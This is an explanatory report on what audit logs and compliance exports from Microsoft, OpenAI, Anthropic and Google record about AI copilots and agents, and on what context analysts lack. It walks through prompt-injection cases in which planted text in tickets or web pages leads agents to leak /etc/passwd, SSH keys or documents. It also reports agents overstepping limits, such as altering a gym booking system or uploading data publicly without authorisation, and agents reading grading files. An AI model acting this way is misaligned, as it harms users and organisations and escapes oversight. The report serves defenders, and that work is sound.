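# Security monitoring of AI copilots and agents: what the logs record and what context they lack

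## What a security team must establish about an agent's action

Security monitoring means collecting records of what happens on an organisation's computers and online services, and searching them for signs of an attack, a leak or a broken rule. Security analysts have long dealt with people and with programs that follow their code. AI systems that read company documents, call other services and run commands do not behave quite like either, and older kinds of records describe them poorly.

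### Copilots, agents and the records they leave

A copilot is an AI assistant inside other software, such as a mail client or a code editor, that answers a user's requests, often by reading the organisation's data. An agent carries out a task in several steps, with little or no human approval of each step. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, adds that agents work towards an outcome even when the user has defined it loosely, adapt to results and sometimes create subagents for parts of the work. The two categories overlap, because a copilot that can send mail or run a script is already acting as an agent.

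Copilots and agents are both built on a large language model, which on its own can only produce text. To do anything else, the model needs a surrounding program that runs tools for it. A tool call is the model's request to run an outside function, such as reading a file, running a command or querying a database. The program runs the function and returns the result as text, and the model then produces either another tool call or an answer. A session is one continuous run of this work, from the first prompt to the last action.

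Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The agent program connects to MCP servers, each of which offers a capability such as opening files or searching a ticket queue. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system Uber uses to monitor its own agents, reports that a single online directory listed over 16,800 public servers by 2025.

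A ticket or web page that an agent fetches reaches the model as text, just as the user's request does. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system will read so that the system follows them instead of its user. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AgentSight* on a coding agent told to download and build a small program. The program's README file pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. Following the prompt, the agent read /etc/passwd, the file that lists a Linux machine's user accounts, and sent it to a collection server using a command disguised as a necessary build step.

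Several kinds of record are relevant to an episode like that. An audit log is a service's record of who did what and when, kept for security and compliance. Telemetry is the wider stream of events, measurements and traces that software sends out about its own operation, often for the engineers who maintain it. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records processes, files and network connections on laptops and servers. Analysts collect and search these records in a security information and event management (SIEM) system. Li and colleagues point out that because EDR tools are older than MCP, they record that an agent wrote a file but not the prompt that led to it.

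### The analyst's questions

When an alert shows that an agent on an employee's laptop has opened a file for no obvious reason, the analyst has to find out six things.

1. Who asked for the work? It may have been an employee, a timer or another agent.
2. Which agent acted? The name of the model does not settle this, since any number of agents can run on the same one.
3. Under whose permission did it act?
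4. On what input did it act, counting everything the model had read by then as well as the request?
5. What was the result, both on the machine and outside it?
6. Did the action fit the task, and did it fit the rules?

It can be hard to establish whether an agent's action was permitted. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent on a user's machine typically runs with that user's privileges. The operating system may therefore record the user as the actor whether she typed the command herself or never knew about it.

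An agent can also break rules while completing its task, even when no attacker is involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that was asked to book gym classes for its user in Australia. It changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. Bühler and colleagues cite a similar case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but it uploaded the data to a public paste service without authorisation to get a web address that its browser tool could cite.

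A correct result is weak evidence that an agent acted properly. Bühler and colleagues ran an agent three times on each of 77 benchmark tasks and examined the tasks where all three runs passed the tests. In 18% of these cases the agent had done things unrelated to the task, and in 7% it had read the files used for grading. The figures come from one agent program on one benchmark, so they give little indication of how often this happens in an office. They do show that checking an agent's output can fail to reveal improper conduct.

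Other lists of questions overlap with these six. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) adds that a policy layer outside the model should make and record the decision to allow an action. This is a sensible addition, because a model's own explanation of why it was entitled to act does not authorise the action. Goli also asks whether the organisation can stop the agent, which is more a matter of control than of evidence.

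Few organisations seem able to answer all of this. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, of whom 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Both figures are self-reported, and the second may well be too high. The standards are also unfinished. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were still asking the public how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-resistant form, and how to tie those actions back to a human's authorisation. Their questions appear in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST.

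### Why a log of events used to go further

An ordinary log entry records an account, an action, an object and a time. Even when only people and fixed programs acted, it seldom recorded the reason, but it was useful because the analyst knew where else to look. If an employee copied a folder, the analyst could identify her from the account and call her. If a backup program opened every file at two in the morning, its code and schedule explained why, and it would do the same the next night. This reasoning was never fully reliable, because an attacker could be using a stolen password, but it was good enough for routine work.

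An agent's steps depend on the text the model has received so far in the session, so if nobody keeps that text, the explanation for those steps is lost. Zheng and colleagues compare the steps to source code that is created only at run time, because nobody can work out the sequence beforehand. A request to find and fix a bug in a login module, for example, may lead the agent to read files, run a compiler and start tests. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that running the same request again produces a different set of system actions each time, so a rerun is a poor substitute for a record.

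That variation has limits. Bühler and colleagues compared sets of repeated runs by their commands, files and network hosts. In 92.2% of comparisons, runs of the same task were more alike than a set that included a run of another task. We can therefore reasonably describe an agent's normal behaviour, but similarity between runs does not explain why the agent opened a particular file at a particular time.

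Interviewing employees helps less than it did before agents, because an employee can truthfully say what she asked for and still not know what the agent read afterwards. Bühler and colleagues say that the agent's own log of its steps is evidence only as far as the agent is cooperative.

Microsoft's 2026 post *Observability for AI Systems* describes how an attack can pass through a system of AI agents without causing an error. An email agent asks a research agent to look something up on the web. The research agent fetches a page with hidden instructions and passes the text back. The email agent treats the text as trusted input and forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. Response times and error rates stay normal because each component works as designed.

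A new line in /etc/crontab, the file that schedules jobs on a Linux machine, can be proper or hostile depending on what somebody asked for. Bao and colleagues conclude that the request decides which it is, but in some cases both the proper action and the hostile one follow an innocent request.

### A ticket, a key and a web request

The following hypothetical case is based on an example that Li and colleagues mention in passing. An agent is supposed to summarise a ticket in Jira, a widely used tracker for work requests, but instead reads SSH keys and makes a web request. An SSH private key is a secret file that lets its holder log in to other machines.

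An engineer asks the coding agent on her laptop to summarise a ticket. The agent fetches the ticket through an MCP server, runs a short script and gives her a decent summary. The EDR software records that the script, running under her account, opened the private key in her .ssh folder and then made an encrypted connection to the company's hosted ticket service.

In the benign story, the ticket is about a build server that keeps rejecting her logins. A colleague explains in the ticket that the server accepts only certain keys, attaches a list of their fingerprints (short codes that identify a key without revealing it), and asks whether her laptop still has an old key. To report the ticket's status, the agent's script computes the fingerprint of her key and downloads the list to compare, without sending anything secret from the laptop.

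In the malicious story, an outsider emails the company's support address, and a mail rule automatically turns the email into a ticket. He writes an ordinary complaint about failed logins and, below it, adds instructions in white text on a white background for any AI assistant to run a "login diagnostic". The diagnostic reads the private key and attaches it to the ticket, which the outsider can open to collect the key. The engineer gets her summary and doesn't notice the theft.

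The EDR record contains the same process, account, file path and destination in both stories. The number of bytes sent might differ by a few hundred, which is too little evidence to accuse anyone. The destination gives the analyst no lead because this attacker used a service that the company already trusts. A careless attacker would have sent the key to his own server, which the analyst could have noticed as unusual.

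The malicious version is plausible. Li and colleagues emulated a published attack, Agent Flayer, in which an email automatically creates a Jira ticket containing hidden instructions. When a user's code editor retrieves the ticket over MCP, the agent reads local configuration files and sends credentials out in a web request.

### Metadata, content and context

Deciding between two explanations of an agent's action can require metadata, content and context. Metadata records times and identifies the account, agent, tool and file involved. Many logs contain only metadata, so they omit the text of prompts, responses and tool arguments. Content is that text, together with the results that tools return. A transcript is the content of a whole session, or whatever was captured of it. Context is what an analyst needs to interpret the metadata and content: the permissions in force, the origin of each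 input, the agent's normal behaviour and the organisation's policy.

| Fact | Level | Benign story | Malicious story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, process, file path, destination | Metadata | Engineer's account, script, private key, ticket service | The same |
| Names and order of tool calls | Metadata | Fetch ticket, run command | The same |
| Engineer's prompt | Content | Summarise this ticket | The same |
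| Text of the ticket | Content | A question about a fingerprint | A hidden order to attach the key |
| Text of the script | Content | Computes a fingerprint, downloads a list | Reads the key, uploads it |
| Author of the ticket | Context | A colleague | An unknown outside sender |
| Policy on agents and private keys | Context | Whatever the company has laid down | The same |

The analyst needs metadata to link the file access to an agent's session. Without that link, she might spend the morning suspecting the engineer. But the metadata doesn't show which explanation of the access is correct.

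Logged content can usually settle this, if the log keeps the right content. A log of only the user's prompts would be useless in this case, since the prompt is identical. Even a full transcript does not replace the records from the machine, because it can omit what a script does. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a helper script that reads the .ssh folder and uploads the keys. The transcript contains one command and none of the files or hosts that the script touched. The transcript would probably include the code if the agent in the example had written its script during the session. But if the script had already been on the disk, the transcript might include only its name, and the analyst would need the EDR record to learn that a key was involved.

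Keeping content can also be dangerous. A script that prints a key to the screen leaves a copy of it in the transcript, and another in the SIEM if the transcript goes there. Li and colleagues describe Uber's precautions, which include automatically removing secrets where possible and restricting access to security staff.

If the ticket instead said in plain view, "Please attach your private key so that we can test it," the request would be bad practice to correct if it came from a colleague, but attempted theft if it came from an outsider. The words, the script and the key's destination would be the same in both cases, so a security team could distinguish them only by the origin of the text. Security researchers call a record of that origin, and of what the text went on to influence, provenance. Microsoft's list of what to capture includes it along with the prompts, the tool arguments and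 the permissions in effect.

The analyst must also establish whether the action broke company policy, which is a separate question from whether it was an attack. If the company forbids agents to open private keys, she has a violation to write up even if the agent opened the key for a benign reason. If the company has no such rule, she has a gap in policy to report. The agent's normal behaviour affects how closely she should investigate. An agent that opens the key several times a day, because it fetches code from a server that requires it, gives her less cause for alarm than an agent that has never done so before.

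Much of this context is stored outside the agent's own log, in the account management system, the ticket service or a policy document, and it changes over time as administrators change permissions and people edit tickets. An analyst who looks up the ticket's author and the agent's permissions a month later may find only their current state. Goli argues that the evidence should show the permissions that applied when the action occurred, and that a policy of minimal access does not prove the agent had minimal access that day.

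## Reading the audit records of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Companies use Copilot Studio to build their own agents. Both products write to the audit log in Purview, Microsoft's suite of compliance and data protection tools. In June, Microsoft (2026) published a guide for investigators that describes this telemetry as "metadata-first". An analyst can learn a good deal from the metadata, but she has to get the text of a conversation from a different store, which has different permissions, before a separate retention rule deletes it.

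Organisations with auditing switched on get Copilot records without further setup, according to Microsoft's reference page of February 2026. Each prompt produces one record, so a question with two follow-ups produces three, according to *Using Audit Events to Determine Level of Copilot Activity* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2024). A search of the log can return the same event more than once, so analysts should remove duplicates before counting records.

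### One record, field by field

The sample below is shortened from Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* as it appeared in April 2026. A user asked Copilot a question in a chat window, and Copilot read a Word document and searched the web.

```json
{
  "CreationTime": "2023-12-14T02:11:55",
  "Operation": "CopilotInteraction",
  "UserId": "admin@…",
  "ClientIP": "2401:4900:…",
  "CopilotEventData": {
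    "AppHost": "Bing",
    "ThreadId": "19:Xn3u…@thread.v2",
    "Contexts": [],
    "Messages": [
      {"Id": "1715186983849", "isPrompt": true},
      {"Id": "1715186984291", "isPrompt": false}
    ],
    "AccessedResources": [{
      "Name": "Document1.docx",
      "Type": "docx",
      "Action": "Read",
      "SensitivityLabelId": "f41ab342-…"
    }],
    "AISystemPlugin": [{"Name": "BuiltIn", "Id": "BingWebSearch"}],
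    "ModelTransparencyDetails": [{"ModelName": "DEEP_LEO"}]
  }
}
```

The table covers the simpler fields, including AgentId. This sample doesn't contain AgentId, but Microsoft's reference page lists it for conversations with an agent.

| Field | What an analyst may infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| UserId, ClientIP | The account behind the request and its network address | Whether the account's owner was at the keyboard |
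| AppHost | The program or site that hosted the conversation | What the user was doing there; "Bing" also covers the Edge browser and the Office mobile apps |
| AgentId | The agent that took part, often with its type, such as a custom agent from Copilot Studio | The agent's instructions and permissions at the time |
| ThreadId | Which records belong to one conversation | Whether an earlier message influenced this answer |
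| Contexts | Where the user was: a document, a meeting, a chat | Whether Copilot read the document |
| ModelTransparencyDetails | The model's name, version and provider | Often some of these, since the sample has only a name |

Contexts and AccessedResources are easy to confuse. In another of Microsoft's samples, a user works with Copilot inside a Word file called AboutElephants.docx. Contexts identifies the file, but AccessedResources is empty. An analyst who searches only AccessedResources for a confidential document would miss a conversation that took place in that document.

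AccessedResources lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot used for its answer, although *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a period when file details were missing. Each entry has an Action, commonly read, create or modify, and a Status for success or failure. If Copilot tried to read a salary file and failed, the analyst probably has no disclosure to report, but she may still want to know why it tried. PolicyDetails identifies the policy and rules that blocked or restricted access. SensitivityLabelId gives the file's confidentiality label as a code, which she has to look up. She may infer from a successful read that Copilot opened the item during this conversation, but not how much of it reached the answer.

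The entry can also include XPIADetected, a yes/no flag for a cross prompt injection attack, Microsoft's term for prompt injection. The flag applies to a single resource, so it identifies the document that triggered the detector, but it doesn't include the triggering text or show whether Copilot followed it. Opening the document may not reveal that text if the author has edited it since. If the flag is false, the document may still contain an injection that the detector missed.

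Each entry in the Messages field has an identifier, a mark that separates prompts from responses, and sometimes a JailbreakDetected flag for a prompt that seems to be trying to get the model to break its rules, but it does not include the text of the message. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's guide for investigators treats a true value for the flag as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. Microsoft defines a Size field but does not currently use it, so the entry for a three-word question looks the same as the entry for a pasted contract.

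The formal schema in Microsoft's events overview omits AgentId, Status, PolicyDetails, XPIADetected and JailbreakDetected, all of which the reference page defines. A team that builds its parser from the schema alone could drop the fields it most needs for security work. It should check its own records for these fields before writing detection rules that use them.

### Whether a listed plugin was used

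A plugin connects Copilot to another service, such as a customer database. Microsoft's reference page defines the AISystemPlugin field as the plugins "enabled for the Copilot interaction", but defines the Name inside it as the plugin that Copilot "uses in generating the response". Under the first definition, an entry for the customer database shows only that Copilot could have queried it, while under the second, the entry is evidence of a query.

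On its reference page, Microsoft tells administrators to look for the value BingWebSearch to find out whether Copilot consulted the public web, so that value counts as evidence of use. Microsoft gives no such guidance for other plugins, so until somebody has tested one, an analyst should assume its presence in the record shows only that it was enabled. A simple test is to enable a plugin on a test account, ask Copilot something that doesn't require it, and check whether the plugin appears in the record.

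Even when Copilot certainly used the BingWebSearch plugin, the audit record does not include the search terms or the pages that Copilot read. The schema has no field for the arguments of a tool call or the order of Copilot's steps. An analyst can therefore see that a conversation involved both a confidential file and a web search, but not whether the search included words from the file.

### Agents built in Copilot Studio

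Conversations with a Copilot Studio agent produce the same CopilotInteraction event, and its AppHost field records the channel, such as Teams. According to Microsoft's Copilot Studio page of May 2026, users need a Microsoft 365 licence before the product can record their audit events, some channels produce no logs, and one action can trigger several events. Datadog Security Labs found that an agent open to anonymous users produces no CopilotInteraction event when someone uses it without signing in.

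Copilot Studio also logs the actions of people who build agents, and these events supply some of the context that the interaction record lacks. BotCreate and BotDelete record when an agent is created and deleted. Other events record when a maker publishes an agent, shares it, changes its authentication settings, adds a plugin or edits one of its components. The BotUpdateDetails field contains the properties that changed.

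Suppose an agent that answers questions about holiday leave starts to read payroll files on a Tuesday. An AIPluginOperationCreate event from Monday would give the analyst a person to call and a change to examine. Without the events that record builders' actions, she would know only that the agent's behaviour had changed. Even with them, she would have to work backwards from the agent's current configuration to reconstruct Monday's, so the events do not replace a saved copy of the agent's instructions.

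### Where Microsoft keeps the text

Microsoft has been inconsistent about whether the audit log contains the text of prompts and responses. One Microsoft page describes prompts and responses as "captured in the unified audit log", and another post lists prompt content among the log's metadata. But the sample records contain no prompt or response text, and according to the Copilot Studio page, the audit log holds only an identifier for the transcript. The first two sources probably use "prompts" loosely to mean the events that prompts produce.

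The text itself is stored in a hidden folder of the user's Exchange mailbox, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026) on Microsoft's security blog. An analyst can reach it through data security posture management (DSPM), eDiscovery or Microsoft Graph. DSPM is a Purview console that shows AI activity and the data involved. eDiscovery is Purview's search tool for legal and internal investigations, and Microsoft Graph is the programming interface to Microsoft's online services. The permissions below come from Microsoft's DSPM page of May 2026, its eDiscovery page and its *aiInteractionHistory* page.

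| Route | Permission | Good for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSPM | Content Explorer Content Viewer, or Purview Data Security AI Content Viewer | Opening the text from a single event | Attempts to retrieve the text, without a guarantee |
| eDiscovery | eDiscovery Manager role group | Collecting whole conversations and the files they refer to | A separate search in a legal tool |
| Graph export | AiEnterpriseInteraction.Read.All | Regular, automatic collection | No agents from Copilot Studio |

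A Global Administrator, who can change almost anything in the organisation's Microsoft account, cannot read prompts in DSPM without one of the two viewer roles. Microsoft grants the Graph permission only to applications, which can then read conversations with no user signed in. Anyone who steals such an application's credentials can also read the conversations, so a team that sets up the export has another system to protect.

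Scripts that read the hidden folder directly have stopped working. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* (2026) describes a 2024 script that failed with an access error in May 2026. The export interface does most of what the script did, but it leaves out the free version of Copilot, which eDiscovery still finds. In its output, the body of a response is also often just a pointer to an attachment that holds the answer, so a collector that saves only the body would miss many of the answers.

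The same article reports 1,071 exported interactions from one user's account over one month. Of these, 346 were the user's own prompts and 128 were automatic, such as document summaries that nobody had typed a request for. An analyst who assumed the user had asked for every exported item would be wrong about most of them.

In eDiscovery, a keyword search returns only the messages that match, which can separate a prompt from its response. One option adds the rest of the conversation from 12 hours before and after each match, and another collects the files that a response refers to. Copilot also saves facts about a user, called memories, to personalise later answers. These need a separate search because Microsoft stores them among the mailbox's contacts. A legal hold does not preserve memories, davidrobbins warns, and deleting a conversation does not delete the memory that came from it, so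 the memory can still influence later answers.

#### Joining the text to the audit record

DSPM makes the link itself, but a team that uses the Graph export has to match the records on its own. In Microsoft's examples, the export's sessionId has the same form as the audit record's ThreadId, and the export's id has the same form as the identifiers in Messages. Microsoft does not document joining the two on these fields, but the forms are similar enough that it is worth trying.

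The message identifier counts milliseconds from the start of 1970, so an analyst can check it against the message's creation time. For one message in the export example, the identifier 1731701801008 corresponds to the creation time of 20:16:41.008 on 15 November 2024. Two users could send a message in the same millisecond, so the match should use the thread and the user as well as the message identifier.

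Microsoft's sample audit record is unsuitable for practice. Its message identifiers decode to 8 May 2024, nearly five months after the record's own date, so Microsoft probably pieced the sample together. A team should instead use a test account to send a prompt containing an unusual phrase, find the prompt in the export, and confirm that its identifiers match those in the audit log.

### Whether leaving the text out is justified

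Microsoft's reference pages for the log do not explain why the text is omitted, but privacy is a good reason to leave it out. People paste contracts, medical details and passwords into prompts, and many more people can usually search an audit log than should read such material. Because Microsoft keeps the text separate, an organisation can give an analyst access to the records of every conversation without letting her read what was said.

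The omission is a bigger problem for the analyst than it would be with email, though. When somebody leaks a file by email, the sender, recipient and attachment often establish what happened. A Copilot record, as with the engineer's ticket, can fit either an innocent request or a hidden instruction, and the analyst has to read the conversation to tell which it was.

Keeping text out of the general log still seems right, so long as an analyst with a good reason can get it the same day. That depends mainly on the organisation, which can give a few named analysts a viewer role in advance and keep the text at least as long as the audit records that refer to it. Microsoft also scheduled a change for June 2026 to Insider Risk Management, a Purview tool for spotting harmful conduct by employees. The change lets investigators read AI messages while the tool still replaces the user's name with a pseudonym.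 A prompt can reveal who wrote it, but this is better than giving investigators either full access or none.

### Other companies' AI, and how long records last

Purview can also record the use of AI that Microsoft did not make. The reference page of February 2026 separates the records by how the application reached the organisation:

- CopilotInteraction covers Microsoft's own copilots.
- ConnectedAIAppInteraction covers custom or third-party applications that the organisation has deployed and registered.
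- AIAppInteraction covers third-party applications that it has not deployed, such as a chatbot that an employee opens in a browser. Purview learns of these through data loss prevention, which inspects traffic in the browser or on the network.

The standard audit service covers Microsoft's applications, including those that companies build in Copilot Studio. For AIAppInteraction records and some ConnectedAIAppInteraction records, an administrator first has to turn on pay-as-you-go billing. Microsoft then charges by the number of records and keeps them for 180 days. A search for outside chatbots may therefore return nothing because nobody has turned on the billing.

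The 180 days apply to those paid records. The page gives no retention period for Microsoft's own Copilot records, so a team should check which audit retention period applies to its organisation rather than assume 180 days.

The text of prompts and responses follows yet another retention schedule. Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* assigns most of this text to a policy location called "Microsoft Copilot experiences", which existing policies do not include, so an administrator has to select it. The page puts Copilot in Teams under the Teams policies, but davidrobbins lists all Copilot prompts and responses under the Copilot location, so both locations are worth checking.

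An organisation can set the retention period for conversation text to zero days, which the Copilot Studio page describes as a way to avoid keeping conversations. Audit records still arrive, with identifiers for text that no longer exists. A company may have sound legal reasons for this setting, but its security team should know about it before an incident.

### Getting the records into Sentinel

Searching Purview by hand is too slow for daily monitoring, and some searches are awkward. To find one application's records by AppIdentity, for example, an analyst has to export all the relevant Copilot records and then filter them. Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, can run such queries continuously and raise alerts on the results.

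On 3 February, Matt_Lowe (2026) announced the public preview of the Microsoft Copilot Data Connector for Microsoft Sentinel, which copies the audit records into a Sentinel table called CopilotActivity. A Global Administrator or Security Administrator has to enable it, and Microsoft charges for the data it brings in. The connector copies the audit log's metadata but not the text of prompts and responses.

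The announcement lists 22 record types. Some help an analyst determine who asked for the work. Microsoft365CopilotScheduledPrompt and OutlookCopilotAutomation appear, from their names, to cover Copilot running on a timer or a rule, without anyone typing a prompt. Others record changes to Copilot's plugins and settings. The list omits both types for non-Microsoft applications, so an analyst may have to look for those applications' activity through an older route in Microsoft Defender. Its CloudAppEvents table receives AI activity from the audit log, including activity from unmanaged applications such as DeepSeek.

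CopilotActivity has ordinary columns for the user, the application and the time, but it packs most of the detail into one column, LLMEventData. A query has to unpack that column before it can test anything inside. For example, a query that Verboon published splits out the individual messages and keeps those where JailbreakDetected is true. Microsoft's description of the table under its earlier name defines the AgentId column as the agent's version number, while the audit reference defines it as the agent's unique identifier. The table's description is probably a mistake, but if it is correct, a rule that uses AgentId to group activity by agent would give wrong results.

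Sentinel stores its tables in a Log Analytics workspace, which has its own retention settings. According to Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents*, tables keep data for 30 days by default. Microsoft recommends 90 to 180 days for active searching and allows up to 12 years in total. With the default setting, a team that discovers an attack months later will no longer have these records, and the conversation text may be gone too.

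### What Agent 365 adds

The CopilotInteraction record is designed around a user asking and an assistant answering, so it is not well suited to an agent that works alone. Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents across an organisation, became generally available on 1 May (Microsoft, 2026). Its registry lists agents from Microsoft's tools, agents from partner companies and those that anyone registers through its API. Microsoft also supplies reports on how these agents behave and perform. Security staff see the same inventory in Defender and Purview.

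Purview has gained a matching view of agent activity, along with Insider Risk Management for agents. The preview began in December 2025, and Microsoft scheduled general availability for May 2026. According to Microsoft's notice to administrators, customers need Agent 365 or the Microsoft 365 E7 licence to use it. LevelBlue, which sells security monitoring services, reports that the activity also appears in Defender's CloudAppEvents table.

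At the May launch, Microsoft's coverage of agents that operate with their own credentials and permissions was still in preview. An agent that runs overnight under its own identity acts without an employee prompting each action, so analysts need good records there more than almost anywhere else.

Analysts can already use the inventory to find agents that deserve attention before anything goes wrong. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's guide for investigators includes queries that list active agents, agents with MCP tools and agents that require no user authentication. An agent on both of the last two lists can use outside tools on behalf of unauthenticated users, so it is worth reviewing early. However, these queries only show how an agent is configured. An analyst can see that an agent has a tool for sending mail, but she needs a record of the tool call to know that it sent a message.

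## Exporting records from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and GitHub Copilot

Many companies use other AI products alongside Microsoft's, and the vendors usually keep the fullest records of those products on their own servers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub all let administrators export these records, by download or as a continuous stream to a SIEM. Several of the exports include the text of prompts and tool calls, which the Purview audit log omits. However, they cover only certain plans and ways of accessing the product, and an administrator often has to turn them on first.

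### ChatGPT and Codex

ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers can use OpenAI's Compliance Platform, which has two parts, according to OpenAI's May 2026 help page. The Compliance Logs Platform is a set of append-only logs, to which OpenAI adds new events without changing old ones. The Stateful Compliance API returns data as it stands at the time of the request.

The difference matters when people delete conversations. If an employee pastes a customer list into ChatGPT on Monday and deletes the conversation on Tuesday, a program that reads the current state on Wednesday may not find the conversation, but an append-only log should still hold Monday's messages.

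OpenAI launched the Logs Platform in December 2025. In an update to its *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), the company promised files of JSON records, with each file covering a window of time and available after a delay of minutes. Several firms sell software that collects these files, and their documentation describes the main categories. The table draws on material from Cribl, Elastic and Enkrypt AI, and on Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview*.

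| Log | Contents |
|---|---|
| CONVERSATION_MESSAGE | Individual messages in ChatGPT conversations |
| CODEX_LOG, CODEX_SECURITY_LOG | Activity of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and its security events |
| APP_LOG | Requests to connected apps, with the input, the results, the user and the conversation |
| APP_AUTH_LOG | Users linking and unlinking apps |
| CUSTOM_AGENTS_LOG | Messages from runs of custom agents, and the agents' instructions |
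| AUDIT_LOG, AUTH_LOG | Administrators' actions, and sign-ins |

The app log would be valuable in a case like the engineer's ticket, because the ticket service's results could include the hidden instruction. The custom agents log includes the agent's instructions, whereas an analyst investigating a Copilot Studio agent has to reconstruct them from a history of changes.

For Codex, Enkrypt AI lists prompts, responses, and tool and MCP calls from the command line, editor extensions, the web and OpenAI's software development kit. But Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Governance APIs*, warns that the exports omit sessions that use an API key. If a build server starts Codex with such a key, the session is missing from the export, even though the same command would appear if a developer ran it after signing in through ChatGPT. Vaughan recommends the ChatGPT login even for build servers. According to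 OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company requires this login for its own staff and ties their access to its enterprise workspace so that their Codex activity reaches the compliance logs.

These logs also exclude software that a company builds on OpenAI's API. A customer service bot built this way could be the company's most exposed AI system and still be missing from the export, so its developers have to log its requests themselves.

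On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released a new conversation log and deprecated the older stateful route, which it scheduled for removal on 5 June. A collector that still relied on the old route after its removal would have stopped receiving conversations, but the SIEM would have looked healthy because other OpenAI records kept arriving. An analyst can check for this gap by searching for conversation messages dated after 5 June.

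The Logs Platform keeps data for 30 days, and OpenAI advises customers who need it longer to download it continuously. OpenAI's sample script downloads one event type at a time. A team that copies this design has to add each new event type by hand, so it should periodically check its list against OpenAI's documentation.

### Claude, Cowork and Claude Code

Anthropic's Compliance API supplies an activity feed of events such as logins, administrators' actions and configuration changes. It can also supply content, including chats, uploaded files, projects and transcripts of agent sessions. Claude Enterprise customers can get both, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. Customers of the Claude Platform, which developers use to call the models from their own software, get the activity feed without prompts or responses.

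At first, neither the audit logs nor the Compliance API covered Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A security team could therefore read an employee's chats with Claude but had no central record of the tasks she gave Claude to carry out with her files, even though such tasks are riskier than chats.

*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced transcripts for Cowork and for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a beta for Claude Enterprise customers. The announcement is undated but was online by 11 August 2026. Anthropic's integrations guide labels only Claude Science and the add-ins for Microsoft 365 as beta, and the announcement mentions neither. The guide is therefore probably newer, and Cowork and Claude Code have probably left beta. A company with a legal duty to keep these records should ask Anthropic to confirm this.

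Each transcript includes prompts, responses and tool activity, along with a verified user ID, an email address, message identifiers and times. The announcement describes the tool call content as "web and MCP", so the transcripts may not cover everything Claude Code does. A coding agent does much of its work by running commands and editing files on the developer's machine, which are neither web nor MCP calls. A team can check its own export for these actions before relying on the transcripts to include them.

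The extension covers Cowork on the desktop, web and mobile, and Claude Code on the command line and in the desktop app. Anthropic excludes three other ways of using Claude Code:

- Claude Code on the web
- Claude Code through the Claude Platform
- sessions on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, the cloud services through which other companies offer Claude

In a big company, the cloud services could be the largest of these gaps, because a department can start using Claude through an existing cloud contract without involving whoever manages the Claude Enterprise account.

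Only the organisation's Primary Owner can turn on the API for Claude Enterprise. Ordinary administrators cannot see the settings page, so a security team may need to find out who the Primary Owner is before it can collect anything.

Not every Compliance API integration collects the text of conversations. According to Anthropic's guide, Datadog's integration collects administrators' activity, API key events and authentication from the Claude Platform, while Global Relay's archives conversations and files from Claude Enterprise. An analyst with only Datadog's integration would have no conversations to read.

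Anthropic's announcement gives neither a delivery time nor a retention period. A team can measure the delay with a test session, and should find out how long transcripts are kept before relying on fetching them later.

### Gemini in Google Workspace

Google records metadata about Gemini in the Admin console's log events and keeps text in Vault, its tool for legal searches and retention. The log events cover Gemini across Workspace, Google's suite of office programs, but contain little detail about each use. Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* defines four parameters: the action, the application, a broad category, and the place in the interface where the interaction began.

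If an employee asks Gemini to summarise an email thread, the record might contain the action summarize_thread, the application gmail and the category active_summarize. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* also lists the user's address, the time, and details of the device and network. The documented fields identify neither the thread nor the prompt, whereas Microsoft's Copilot record lists the files and emails that Copilot used. The action search_web indicates a web search without giving the search terms, and classic_use_case_gemini stands for any action in the separate Gemini app. The category inactive covers events in which the user was not actively engaging with Gemini, so an analyst should not treat them as requests.

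Gmail's log can fill part of this gap. Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025) announced an event for each time Gemini accesses a message on a user's behalf. The event lists the acting application as "Gemini or Gemini for Workspace", so an analyst can distinguish Gemini's access from the employee's. The analyst can then match the Gmail event to the Gemini event by user and time, although two requests in quick succession may be hard to tell apart.

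Gemini events normally arrive within a couple of minutes, and Google keeps them for six months, according to its *Data retention and lag times*. Google warns that some events may arrive late or, in rare cases, never appear. Administrators cannot extend the six months, but they can copy the events to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Google announced this option in *Export Gemini Audit logs to BigQuery* (2025).

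#### Where Google keeps the text

Google Vault can search and export prompts and responses from the Gemini app. In June, Google (2026) added retention rules and legal holds, which preserve a conversation even if the user deletes it. These features are available to customers with Business Plus, Enterprise Standard, Enterprise Plus and several other editions, and to those who buy Vault as an add-on. An export also includes messages from 12 hours before and after a match, the same window as Microsoft's eDiscovery option.

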